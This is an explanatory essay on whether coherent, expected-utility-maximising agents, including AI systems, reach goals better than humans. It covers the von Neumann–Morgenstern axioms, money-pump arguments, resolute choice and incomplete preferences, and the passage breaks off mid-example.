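# Coherent preferences and goal attainment: would a more coherent agent outperform humans?

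## Preferences, coherence and success in reaching goals

Decision theorists call an agent's preferences coherent when they fit together well enough that one could describe the agent as maximising a single quantity, its utility. The agent may be a person, a firm, a public agency or a computer program. People's preferences often fall short of this standard, and some writers on artificial intelligence infer that a machine with more coherent preferences would beat people and their institutions at reaching goals. *Agency and Coherence*, an online essay, argues that a coherent agent will reach its goal more often than an incoherent counterpart would, and that once coherent agents are common they will actively exploit the incoherent ones. The question is whether coherent preferences make an agent better at reaching its goals, and under what conditions.

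This kind of incoherence is common. Suppose a woman is choosing among three cars and focuses on a different quality in each comparison. She prefers B to A for its speed, C to B for its safety, and A to C for its looks. She has a sensible reason for each preference, but whichever car she buys, she likes one of the others better.

### The preference relation and its axioms

Describing what an agent wants requires a ranking of alternatives, not just a list of goals. *2534 Lecture 2*, a University of Toronto lecture on utility theory, illustrates this with the goal "coffee", which gives no guidance when there is no coffee or when getting it takes a thirty-minute wait. A ranking of coffee over orange juice and orange juice over tea does give guidance, because it also covers the alternatives.

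A preference relation ranks an agent's options pair by pair. For any two options A and B, the agent prefers one of them, finds them equally good, or has no view on how they compare. The options can include lotteries, which yield one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Preferences are coherent, in the sense that matters for most of the arguments, when they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An official violates it if she cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and does not find them equally good either.
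- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The car buyer violates it.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B. A man violates it if he would refuse any chance of death, however tiny, for an otherwise certain gain of ten dollars.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. Someone violates it who prefers tea to coffee, but would rather toss a coin for coffee or juice than toss a coin for tea or juice.

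All four axioms have critics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* covers the main disputes. The dispute over completeness depends on what a preference is. Many economists have treated preferences as mere records of choices, which makes the axiom hold automatically, since the official must eventually fund one programme or the other. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On this view, the official may lack a judgement about the two programmes, and many philosophers don't consider that irrational as long as she could form one without violating the other axioms.

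Larry Temkin and others argue that when different features matter in different comparisons, there is no reason to expect preferences to be transitive. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with. A more practical defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it with less than it could have kept. As for continuity, the man who refuses the gamble on his life would probably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill he had dropped, which also risks his life for a small gain.

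### Expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s what the four axioms amount to when taken together. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four, then there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse holds too: an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. For a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

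EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … 

A representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising a function.

The construction of u assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any outcome in between and some lottery over the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each prize in a more complicated lottery to be replaced with its equivalent lottery over the best and worst. This reduces every lottery to an overall chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

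The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4·1 + 1/4·0 = 0.75. A ticket with even chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam then has an expected utility of 0.5·0.75 + 0.5·0 = 0.375, while a ticket with a 40% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.4. A traveller with coherent preferences would choose the second ticket.

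The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature. If Amsterdam is set to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok becomes 4 and the tickets come to 2.5 and 2.6, but the order of preference stays the same. The theorem implies only that such numbers exist, not that the traveller calculates with them or that they measure something the traveller feels.

The formula also shows why a well-known pattern of human choice, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, violates independence. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the larger prize. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first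 choice implies that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. If each lottery is a draw from 100 tickets, the two problems differ only in what happens on 66 of them, and on those tickets the two options in each problem pay the same. Many people who understand this still keep their choices and do not feel foolish. Expected utility remains the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but the entry lists four standing challenges to it: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

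### Three things that go by the name of coherence

The axioms concern how an agent's preferences fit together at one time. In *Coherence*, a survey of how philosophers use the word, Worsnip classes a cycle like the car buyer's as a "formal" clash. We can tell that preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is incoherent without knowing what A, B and C are, or anything about the agent's circumstances. This makes formal coherence easy to check, but also a rather weak requirement. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue that avoiding clashes is not enough, since a set of random, unrelated attitudes also contains none. They would reserve the word for attitudes that support one another.

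Writers on AI often use "coherence" differently, to mean the steady pursuit of one goal over time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) used it this way in his "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. In his view, acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and it gets harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex.

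A third usage is statistical. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures incoherence across repeated attempts at the same task, as the share of an AI model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than a consistent tendency to err in one direction. In this sense, a highly coherent model can still make mistakes, but it tends to make the same ones each time.

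An agent can have any of these without the others. If the car buyer gives the same three answers every time she is asked, she is perfectly repeatable but still violates transitivity. A man who wakes each morning with a new complete and transitive ranking of everything might train for a marathon on Monday and give it up for the piano on Tuesday. His preferences satisfy all four axioms at any given moment, but after a month he has made little progress toward any goal. A campaigner who has spent thirty years working to clean up a river pursues her goal steadily, but her preferences are incomplete if she cannot say whether she would rather have the salmon back or the water safe for swimming. If a darts player always aims at the bull's-eye and her darts scatter evenly around it, nearly all of her error is variation between throws, even though her goal stays the same.

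The statistical measure can also be high for things that have no goals. A critical reply, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a rock and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question are both extremely coherent by this definition. This is a fair objection to treating the measure as a measure of purpose, but not to using it to break down errors by type.

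### Intelligence, goal-directedness and the quality of goals

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, predict and work out means to an end. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has almost none, but it is coherent in every sense above. Its switching fits a simple utility function (the closer to 20, the better), its target stays the same for years, and it does the same thing in the same conditions. A clever procrastinator is intelligent but incoherent. She can solve problems that her colleagues can't, but every evening she prefers to spend the next day finishing her thesis rather than going out, and the next day she goes out instead.

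The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that consistent choice is a poor measure of rationality. *Some Choice Adjectives*, Outlook India's review of his work, makes the point that a person may be "consistently moronic". Sohl-Dickstein treated intelligence and coherence as separate quantities and had experts rank animals, people, organisations and machine learning models on each independently. According to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, the experts judged the smarter entities to be less coherent. These judgements were subjective, so they are evidence more of how people see the relation between intelligence and coherence than of the relation itself.

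Goal-directedness is a further property, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A thermostat is goal-directed in this sense only within the narrow range of conditions its designers foresaw. If someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat will run the boiler all night, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would close the window.

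Formalizing this has proved harder than stating the axioms. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has goals, only a question of how well that description fits. They apply this to policies, which are rules that assign an action to every situation. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing the actions themselves at random.

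Xu and Rivera tried this in ten thousand randomly generated toy worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The policies that scored high tended to keep more states within reach and to stay put less often. Because the worlds are so small, the result shows that one can compute such a measure, but it is not yet a test of any real agent. The approach does avoid a problem with the bare idea of utility maximisation, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

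None of these properties bears on whether an agent's goals are good. A miser who prefers more money to less in every comparison, and who weighs each gamble by its expected utility, can satisfy the axioms perfectly while living in an unheated house with a fortune under the floor. Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that Sen's own notion of rationality is wider and includes examining one's preferences and considering whether one would want different ones, which the miser has never done. An agent can therefore become more coherent but worse in the judgement of everyone around it, or even in its own later judgement.

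### What it would mean to outperform

The theorem gives no way to compare how much utility two agents get. It fixes each agent's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so there is no common scale between agents. Two travellers may have the same preferences among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, and among all lotteries over them, while for one the options range from living hell to a dream come true and for the other from bad to quite bad. If a machine's outcome has utility 0.9 on its own scale and a person's has 0.6 on hers, we can't tell from those numbers which of them did better.

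If an agent's goals are inferred from its choices alone, so that whatever it picks counts as what it wanted, then it cannot fail, and the claim that coherent agents succeed more often becomes empty. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, argues that it is. In his best-known example, a guest declines the last apple in a bowl so as not to look greedy, but takes one when there are several. Judged by his choices alone, he is inconsistent, since he chose no apple over an apple and then an apple over no apple. But he wants both the fruit and his good name, and given those goals he chose correctly each time. Osmani concludes that internal consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for maximising an objective. The apple example shows that it is not necessary. A commuter who wants to get home early but takes the slower of two roads every day shows that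 it is not sufficient, because the commuter's choices are consistent but do not serve the goal.

Success has to be measured against a goal that can be stated without looking at the agent's choices, such as arriving before six, keeping a patient alive for five years, or saving a given sum by retirement. Goal attainment here means how far the agent achieves such a goal. Someone still has to choose the goal, and that choice can decide the result. In a passage of his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complained that economists use one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. These can differ. For example, a nurse who stays on in a poor district may do badly on income but still succeed by the measure she would name herself.

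With success defined this way, different kinds of evidence can settle different parts of the question. A proof can establish that, under stated conditions, an agent with a certain flaw in its preferences would accept a loss that a coherent agent would avoid, but it cannot establish how often anyone meets those conditions. Formal models of competition or of limited computing power can also identify when the benefits of coherence outweigh its drawbacks and when they do not, but the results depend on the modeller's assumptions.

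Experiments on people can relate the consistency of someone's choices to an outcome such as wealth, but intelligence, schooling and patience may produce both the consistency and the wealth. Researchers can also compare agencies and firms that have one clear mission with those that have several. However, if they measure only the output named in the single mission, the comparison favours the focused organisation and omits whatever it neglected.

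AI systems are in some ways the easiest subjects to study, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, or compare a small model with a large one on identical tasks. But when coherence means repeatability, the researcher computes both coherence and success from the same errors, so a correlation between them may result partly from how they are calculated.

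## The money-pump argument for transitivity and independence

The practical defence of transitivity shows how a person with circular preferences could pay money for nothing. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four axioms of expected utility, uses the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. She can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. If cups A, B and C have one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

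Suppose she is holding A and a trader makes her three offers.

1. He offers C in exchange for A and one cent. She prefers C to A, so she pays.
2. He offers B in exchange for C and one cent. She prefers B to C, so she pays.
3. He offers A in exchange for B and one cent. She prefers A to B, so she pays.

She now has the cup she started with and is three cents poorer, and the trader can offer her the same trades again. Decision theorists call a strategy like hers dominated, meaning that another available strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Here the better strategy was to refuse all three trades.

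The cents can stand for any kind of loss, and the trader need not be a swindler. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, repeats Steve Omohundro's example of a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will waste a lot of time taking taxis between them. The loss can also happen without a trader. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) discusses a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never does visible damage, so it always seems worth the time saved, but people who decide one crossing at a time will eventually leave the lawn in a state that everyone likes less than the original.

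The pump depends on four premises: the coffee drinker's preferences guide each of her choices, she is willing to make small payments, she does not plan ahead, and someone makes her the three offers. The premise about payments is fairly safe. If she strictly prefers one cup to another, she presumably does so by some margin, and the trader can set his price below that margin.

Gustafsson's argument requires only that a person could meet such a trader, even if the offers are unlikely, because he thinks her rationality should not depend on the luck of whom she meets. He adds that the argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. But the frequency of such offers matters a great deal to whether coherent agents do better in practice, and it depends partly on whether exploiters exist in real markets.

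### An agent that looks ahead

The premise that she does not plan ahead is the easiest to attack. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees what the trader is doing can stop trading. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one (backward induction). At the third offer she would swap B for A, so accepting the second offer would leave her with A and three cents poorer. Refusing it would leave her with C and one cent poorer, which she prefers, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her C for a cent, which she prefers to keeping A, so she makes that trade and then stops.

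Many philosophers concluded that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences from money pumps. Rabinowicz agreed until the autumn of 1997, when he found a pump that works on people who look ahead. The trader repeats any offer that the person refuses, making at most three offers. For simplicity, suppose that the swap back to A costs a cent and the other swaps are free.

She will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because every swap on the list gets her a cup she prefers. If she accepts C at the start, the trader offers B. If she then accepts B, the last offer is A for a cent, which she will take. If she refuses B, the trader offers it again, and she will take it. She prefers A minus a cent to B, so she accepts B the first time and ends with A minus a cent. If she refuses C at the start, the trader offers it again. She ends with B if she accepts this time and with C if she refuses.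 She prefers B to C, so she accepts and ends with B. Her choice at the start is therefore between A minus a cent and B. She prefers A minus a cent, so she takes the first trade and ends up paying a cent for the cup she already had. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) describes another sequence of choices with the same effect.

This reasoning requires her to predict that she will choose sensibly even after she has made a choice that was not sensible, and it isn't obvious why she should. *A simpler more compelling money pump with foresight* (2020), by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, avoids the problem with a shorter sequence in which the agent pays at the first step. She again starts with A, and she gets each later offer only if she has refused the one before. The table is easiest to read from the bottom row up.

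| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay one cent and the trader leaves | A minus a cent | She goes on to offer 2 and ends with B | Accept, since she prefers A minus a cent to B |
| 2. Swap A for B, free | B | She goes on to offer 3 and ends with C | Accept, since she prefers B to C |
| 3. Swap A for C, free | C | A | Accept, since she prefers C to A |

She pays at once, although she could have kept A without paying by refusing three times. The argument only requires that she is rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, as long as she has not yet made an irrational choice. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which she pays more than a million dollars, provided that adding a penny to each cup does not change her preferences among them.

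Paying the first cent is sensible given what she knows about herself. Gustafsson accepts this and criticizes her preferences instead, since they are why she can't trust herself to keep A. A more short-sighted coffee drinker would do better in this pump, though she would be vulnerable to the original one. She would consider each offer on its own, so she would refuse to pay for a cup she already had, refuse B because she prefers A, and then accept C for free.

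Rabinowicz accepts that people with foresight can be money-pumped, but doubts that this proves their preferences irrational. He compares the pump with a series of bets that guarantees a loss to someone whose present probabilities don't match the ones she expects to hold later. Both require a persistent trader or bookmaker, and he thinks showing that cyclic preferences are irrational requires another argument. This dispute matters less for goal attainment than for rationality, because the agent loses money whether or not its preferences are irrational.

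### What counts as the same outcome

A person could escape the pump by describing her options more finely. The coffee drinker might say she prefers A minus a cent to B in general, but not when she could have kept A for free. She would then refuse the first offer in the table. She is like Sen's guest, who looks inconsistent only if we count taking the last apple and taking one of several as the same outcome.

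If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, any series of choices becomes consistent and transitivity rules nothing out. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. He applies this to a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so staying at home is two different outcomes, depending on whether the alternative is Rome or mountaineering, and the man's preferences need not form a cycle. Gustafsson thinks it is not reasonable to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped, so the coffee drinker can't use the same defence.

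So the argument depends on a view about which differences are worth caring about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory of choice. It also makes it hard to tell by observation alone whether an agent's preferences are cyclic. An observer who sees the man turn down Rome, then the mountains, then staying home has to decide what the man cares about before calling him incoherent.

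### Ties

Transitivity also forbids some preference patterns that contain ties. Suppose the coffee drinker cares only about taste. She finds one lump as good as two and two as good as three, but prefers three to one. The offers in the table no longer form a money pump, because she has no reason to pay to avoid ending up with B.

Small charges can break the ties. If A is free, B costs one cent and C costs two, she prefers A to B, because they taste the same to her and A is cheaper. For the same reason, she prefers B to C. She still prefers C to A, as long as the sweeter taste is worth more than two cents to her. Her preferences now form a cycle, and the trader can proceed as before.

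Someone who rejects transitivity may also reject this step, since it assumes that adding a small cost to one of two equally good options always makes the other preferable. A person may be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and still be indifferent when Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference works much like being unable to compare the two trips, and he argues against that with a separate money pump, which is part of the dispute over completeness.

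He also has a method that doesn't change the cups' prices. A machine rolls a die with three equally likely results to decide how many lumps of sugar to put in a coffee. On the first setting the results give one, two or three lumps, on the second they give two, three or one, and on the third they give three, one or two. For two of the results, the first setting gives a cup as good as the second setting does, and for the other it gives a better one. The second setting beats the third in the same way, and the third beats the first. If she prefers any gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, her strict preferences over the three settings form a cycle.

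### The Allais choices in two stages

The argument for independence uses the choices Allais described. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a version with round numbers. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. As with the $2,400 version, no utility function fits both preferences.

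The lower-odds choice is the same as the first one with a coin toss in front of it. If the coin lands heads, the person gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, depending on the position of a switch. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of $1 million and would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin then lands tails, she has a 90% chance of $5 million and would rather have the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

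She has paid twice, and the switch is back where it started. Even if the coin had landed heads, she would have been a penny worse off than if she had never touched the switch. Each payment reflects a preference that many people have and can defend, but with the second she abandons the plan she paid for with the first.

Foresight changes the result here too. If she knows that she will want to move the switch back, she doesn't pay the first penny, because it would gain her nothing. She gets the 50% chance of $1 million, although she would have preferred a 45% chance of $5 million if she could have relied on herself to leave the switch alone.

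Gustafsson's pump for independence exploits this. The switch starts at the 90% chance of $5 million, and the trader tells her that if the coin lands tails, she may move it to the certain million for free. She knows she would accept, so doing nothing now gives her a 50% chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the 45% chance of $5 million. The trader offers to remove the later choice for a fee. She pays, and gets the gamble she could have had for free by not moving the switch.

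In the textbook version of Allais's problem, people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Gustafsson builds a money pump for this pattern by using a coin toss to decide which of the two choices an agent with these preferences faces. Suppose the agent gets the 11% chance of $1 million if the coin lands heads and the three-outcome gamble if it lands tails. On heads she would pay to swap for the 10% chance of $5 million, and on tails she would pay to swap for the certain $1 million.

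Before either swap and after both, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Her willingness to swap only exposes her to two possible fees, so if she looks ahead she will pay a smaller fee at the start to avoid the offers. The argument does not require her to be neutral about risk, since the risk is identical before and after.

The same method works for a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", so adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference.

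For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. If a buyer would pay a dollar for any chance of a particular prize, however small, a seller can collect the dollar and make the chance of having to hand over the prize as small as he likes, but not zero.

### Keeping to a plan

The pumps so far have worked on people who choose in one of two ways. A myopic chooser takes each decision as if it were her last. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and picks the best option that her later self will carry out. In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen defended a third approach, which he called resolute choice. A resolute chooser compares whole plans at the start, adopts one, and carries it out even when she would have chosen differently without it.

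| | Three paid swaps | Paying the trader to leave | Paid switch around the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Ends with A, three cents poorer | Ends with C, pays nothing | Pays twice, and the switch ends where it began |
| Sophisticated | Ends with C, pays one cent | Keeps A, pays one cent | Leaves the switch alone |
| Resolute, with a plan to keep A or to take the gamble | Keeps A, pays nothing | Keeps A, pays nothing | Pays once and keeps the 45% chance of $5 million |

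McClennen's case for resoluteness is largely practical. Suppose a resolute chooser and a sophisticated one have the same preferences and both know what choices are coming. The resolute chooser gets the gamble she most prefers before the toss, while the sophisticated one settles for a gamble she likes less or pays to keep herself from switching later.

Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that if a person always carries out the plan she made, and at each point considers only what can still happen, then her preferences must satisfy independence. A resolute chooser who violates independence meets the first condition but not the second, because what might have happened affects what she does now.

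Mark Machina argued in 1989 that there is nothing wrong with this. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them. This violates independence, because a mixture of two equally good outcomes should be no better than either. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to his sister, so she ought to toss again. The mother replies that he has had his chance. Machina thinks that a person whose preferences depend on the whole gamble has no reason to ignore the risks she has already run, and that ignoring them amounts to assuming independence from the start.

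The mother's answer is convincing, but it is a weak case against independence. She seems to value fairness, so "the daughter gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the daughter gets it because her mother said so". If we describe the outcomes that way, her preferences can satisfy all four axioms. It is harder to say this of the Allais gambler. Once the coin has landed tails, she is choosing between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million, and it is not clear why the heads outcome should still matter to her.

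Gustafsson raises this objection against resolute choice in general. If the agent still prefers to deviate when the time comes to carry out the plan, carrying it out means acting against her all-things-considered preference. The plan may have served her ends when she made it, but deviating serves them better now. If adopting the plan changed her preferences, she has escaped the pump by giving up the preferences that made her vulnerable to it, which is what the argument recommended. If adopting it made deviation impossible, she had a way of binding herself that the original problem did not include, and a trader could make that option expensive.

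She might instead care about keeping to plans for their own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational too, because a plan whose original reasons have lapsed is like a sunk cost. Many people would disagree, and most of us think better of a person who does what she said she would do. Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute chooser can't be exploited, but he denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, because he thinks it applies to each action rather than to the whole series.

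These replies concern whether the resolute chooser is rational, not whether she loses money. An agent that can keep to its plans avoids the losses in the table without giving up its odd preferences, so satisfying the axioms is not the only protection. But the agent needs a plan that covers the offers it meets, and it may not have one for a series of trades that nobody foresaw.

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends the Allais preferences more directly. Expected utility theory weights each outcome by its probability alone. Buchak thinks a rational person may also care about features of the gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is, and so may weight the chance of a better outcome at less than its probability.

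Suppose, for example, that a person gives chances of 90%, 50% and 45% the weights 0.8, 0.31 and 0.27, and that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for her. A 90% chance of $5 million is then worth 0.8·1.2 = 0.96 to her, so she prefers a certain $1 million, which is worth 1. But she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, worth 0.27·1.2 = 0.324, to a 50% chance of $1 million, worth 0.31. These are the usual Allais preferences, and both follow from a stable attitude to risk. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose the $5 million gamble in both cases.

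This gives the preferences a rationale but does not remove the two-stage problem. A person who weights risks this way still has to choose myopically, with foresight or resolutely, and the table's results for the coin and switch still apply.

### Theorems about utility and theorems about loss

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not model trades or payments, and it does not imply that someone who violates an axiom will lose anything or that someone who satisfies all of them will do well. For example, a man who consistently prefers less money to more can satisfy all four axioms and still give away his savings.

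Money-pump arguments need further assumptions to show that incoherent preferences lead to loss. Even for simple cycles, Gustafsson needs backward induction, a willingness to pay for what one prefers, and the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. He also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free, and that preferences are irrational in every situation if they could force a person to do this in some possible situation.

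*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the much broader claim that any agent not "viewable as an expected utility agent" uses dominated strategies. In Yudkowsky's clearest example, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all three trades, which is why she could have ended up with more. The essay applies the same reasoning to a hospital budget.

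The example is sound, but it does not support the word "always". The sophisticated gambler who leaves the switch alone violates independence but does not follow a dominated strategy in that problem, and neither does the resolute gambler. For many violations, though, there is some possible series of offers in which an agent who chooses in a given way would do worse than it needed to. Yudkowsky notes that his examples are not proofs, and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument.

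Wald's theorem, from the 1940s, does concern dominated rules. It applies to someone who must act without knowing the true state of the world, perhaps after seeing some data. A rule assigns an action to each possible set of data. In the simplest version the assumptions are these:

- There are finitely many possible states of the world.
- A known number measures the loss from each action in each state.
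- The probabilities of the data in each state are known, so that every rule has an average loss in each state.
- The decision-maker may pick rules at random, with any probabilities, and judges the result by its average loss in each state.
- The set of average losses that the available rules can produce is bounded and includes its own boundary.

Under these assumptions, every undominated rule minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Conversely, a rule that minimises expected loss is undominated if every state has a probability above zero. With infinitely many states, the result needs further conditions.

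For example, a farmer has to choose one of three crops without data on whether the year will be wet or dry. The first crop loses 0 in a wet year and 10 in a dry one. The second loses 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, and the third loses 6 either way. Whatever the probability of a wet year, either the first or the second crop has an expected loss of 5 or less, so the third is never the best choice. Choosing between the first two by coin toss has an expected loss of 5 in both kinds of year, so it dominates the third crop, as the theorem implies.

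But the coin gives the farmer a loss of either 0 or 10, not a certain 5, and if a loss of 10 would make him lose the farm, he may well prefer a certain loss of 6. A defender of the theorem can fairly reply that the numbers must then be wrong, and that losing the farm should count as 100. But this means measuring losses on a scale where only the average matters when the chances are known, which is already expected utility. The theorem gives a reason to act as if one had probabilities for the states, but it can't be the argument for independence, because it assumes the way of valuing gambles that the Allais gambler rejects.

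Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. The example of the resolute gambler supports the claim that it isn't necessary, but only for avoiding loss. The example of the man who gives away his savings supports the claim that it isn't sufficient, if rationality includes having sensible preferences.

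Coherence does not always prevent missed gains either. Suppose a trader keeps offering a perfectly coherent person another dollar, without end, but anyone who accepts every offer must return the money and pay a fee. Accepting each offer seems better than stopping, but accepting all of them is the worst thing she can do. Gustafsson argues that a person who reasons backwards is not required to accept every offer, so she avoids the fee. But wherever she stops, she passes up another dollar she could have had. He therefore treats paying for what one could have kept as the sign of irrationality, but not passing up a sure gain.

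It also doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids predictable losses. Suppose a thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them, picked at random, or try something that has a 1% chance of saving them all. If she maximises the expected number saved, she takes the 1% chance, because it saves ten people in expectation. She will almost certainly save nobody, but the attempt raises each person's chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%, so all of them would want her to try it.

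Independence can lead to the same choice in small steps. Suppose that at each step she considers saving the current number of people for certain to be as good as a coin toss that saves either twice as many or nobody. After seven steps, a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128 people is as good to her as saving one for certain. A 1 in 100 chance of saving a thousand is better still, because it is more likely to succeed and would save more people.

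Unlike the loss of three cents, this predictable loss brings a benefit. Over a hundred such emergencies, the rescuer would save a thousand people on average, while a colleague who always chose the safe option would save a hundred. There would also be a 37% chance that the rescuer saved no one.

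## Whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, points this out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He thinks an agent can violate completeness without exposing itself to loss. If he is right, an agent could depart from expected utility theory without being exploitable, and the arguments for the other three axioms would lose a premise.

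In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) describe incomplete preferences as ubiquitous in ordinary life and object that orthodox decision theory provides no guidance for people who have them.

### Gaps and ties

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe a person who could become either a lawyer or a poet. Law would pay better, and poetry would be more fulfilling. She can't weigh pay precisely against fulfilment, so she prefers neither career to the other. If the law job paid one dollar more, she would prefer it to the original law job, but she still wouldn't prefer it to poetry.

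That means she has a preferential gap between the two careers. If she had found them equally good, the extra dollar would have made her prefer the improved one, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots makes that pot preferable. Any improvement to one option, however small, is enough to end indifference, but a preferential gap can remain after some improvements. A large enough raise might well make her choose law, so the gap has limits, even if she can't say where they are.

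Thornley uses this test to argue against the idea that completeness holds automatically because an agent always has to choose something. Someone who tosses a coin between law and poetry could be indifferent or could have a gap in her preferences. To find out which, an observer would have to add the dollar to one option and see whether she still tosses the coin.

Philosophers have often taken such cases to be a problem for rational choice. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) suggest in *Small amendment arguments* that they are a problem only if preferences are complete. If having no preference always meant a tie, law with the extra dollar would tie with poetry, and poetry would tie with law, yet law with the dollar would beat law without it. That would violate transitivity. If she has gaps in her preferences instead of ties, transitivity is not violated.

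### A pump the agent can decline

Call the law job A, the law job with the extra dollar A+, and the poetry job B. Suppose she has an offer of A+ and knows she will get two chances to swap.

1. She can swap A+ for B. She has no preference between them, so she may accept.
2. If she accepted, she can swap B for A. She has no preference here either, so she may accept again.

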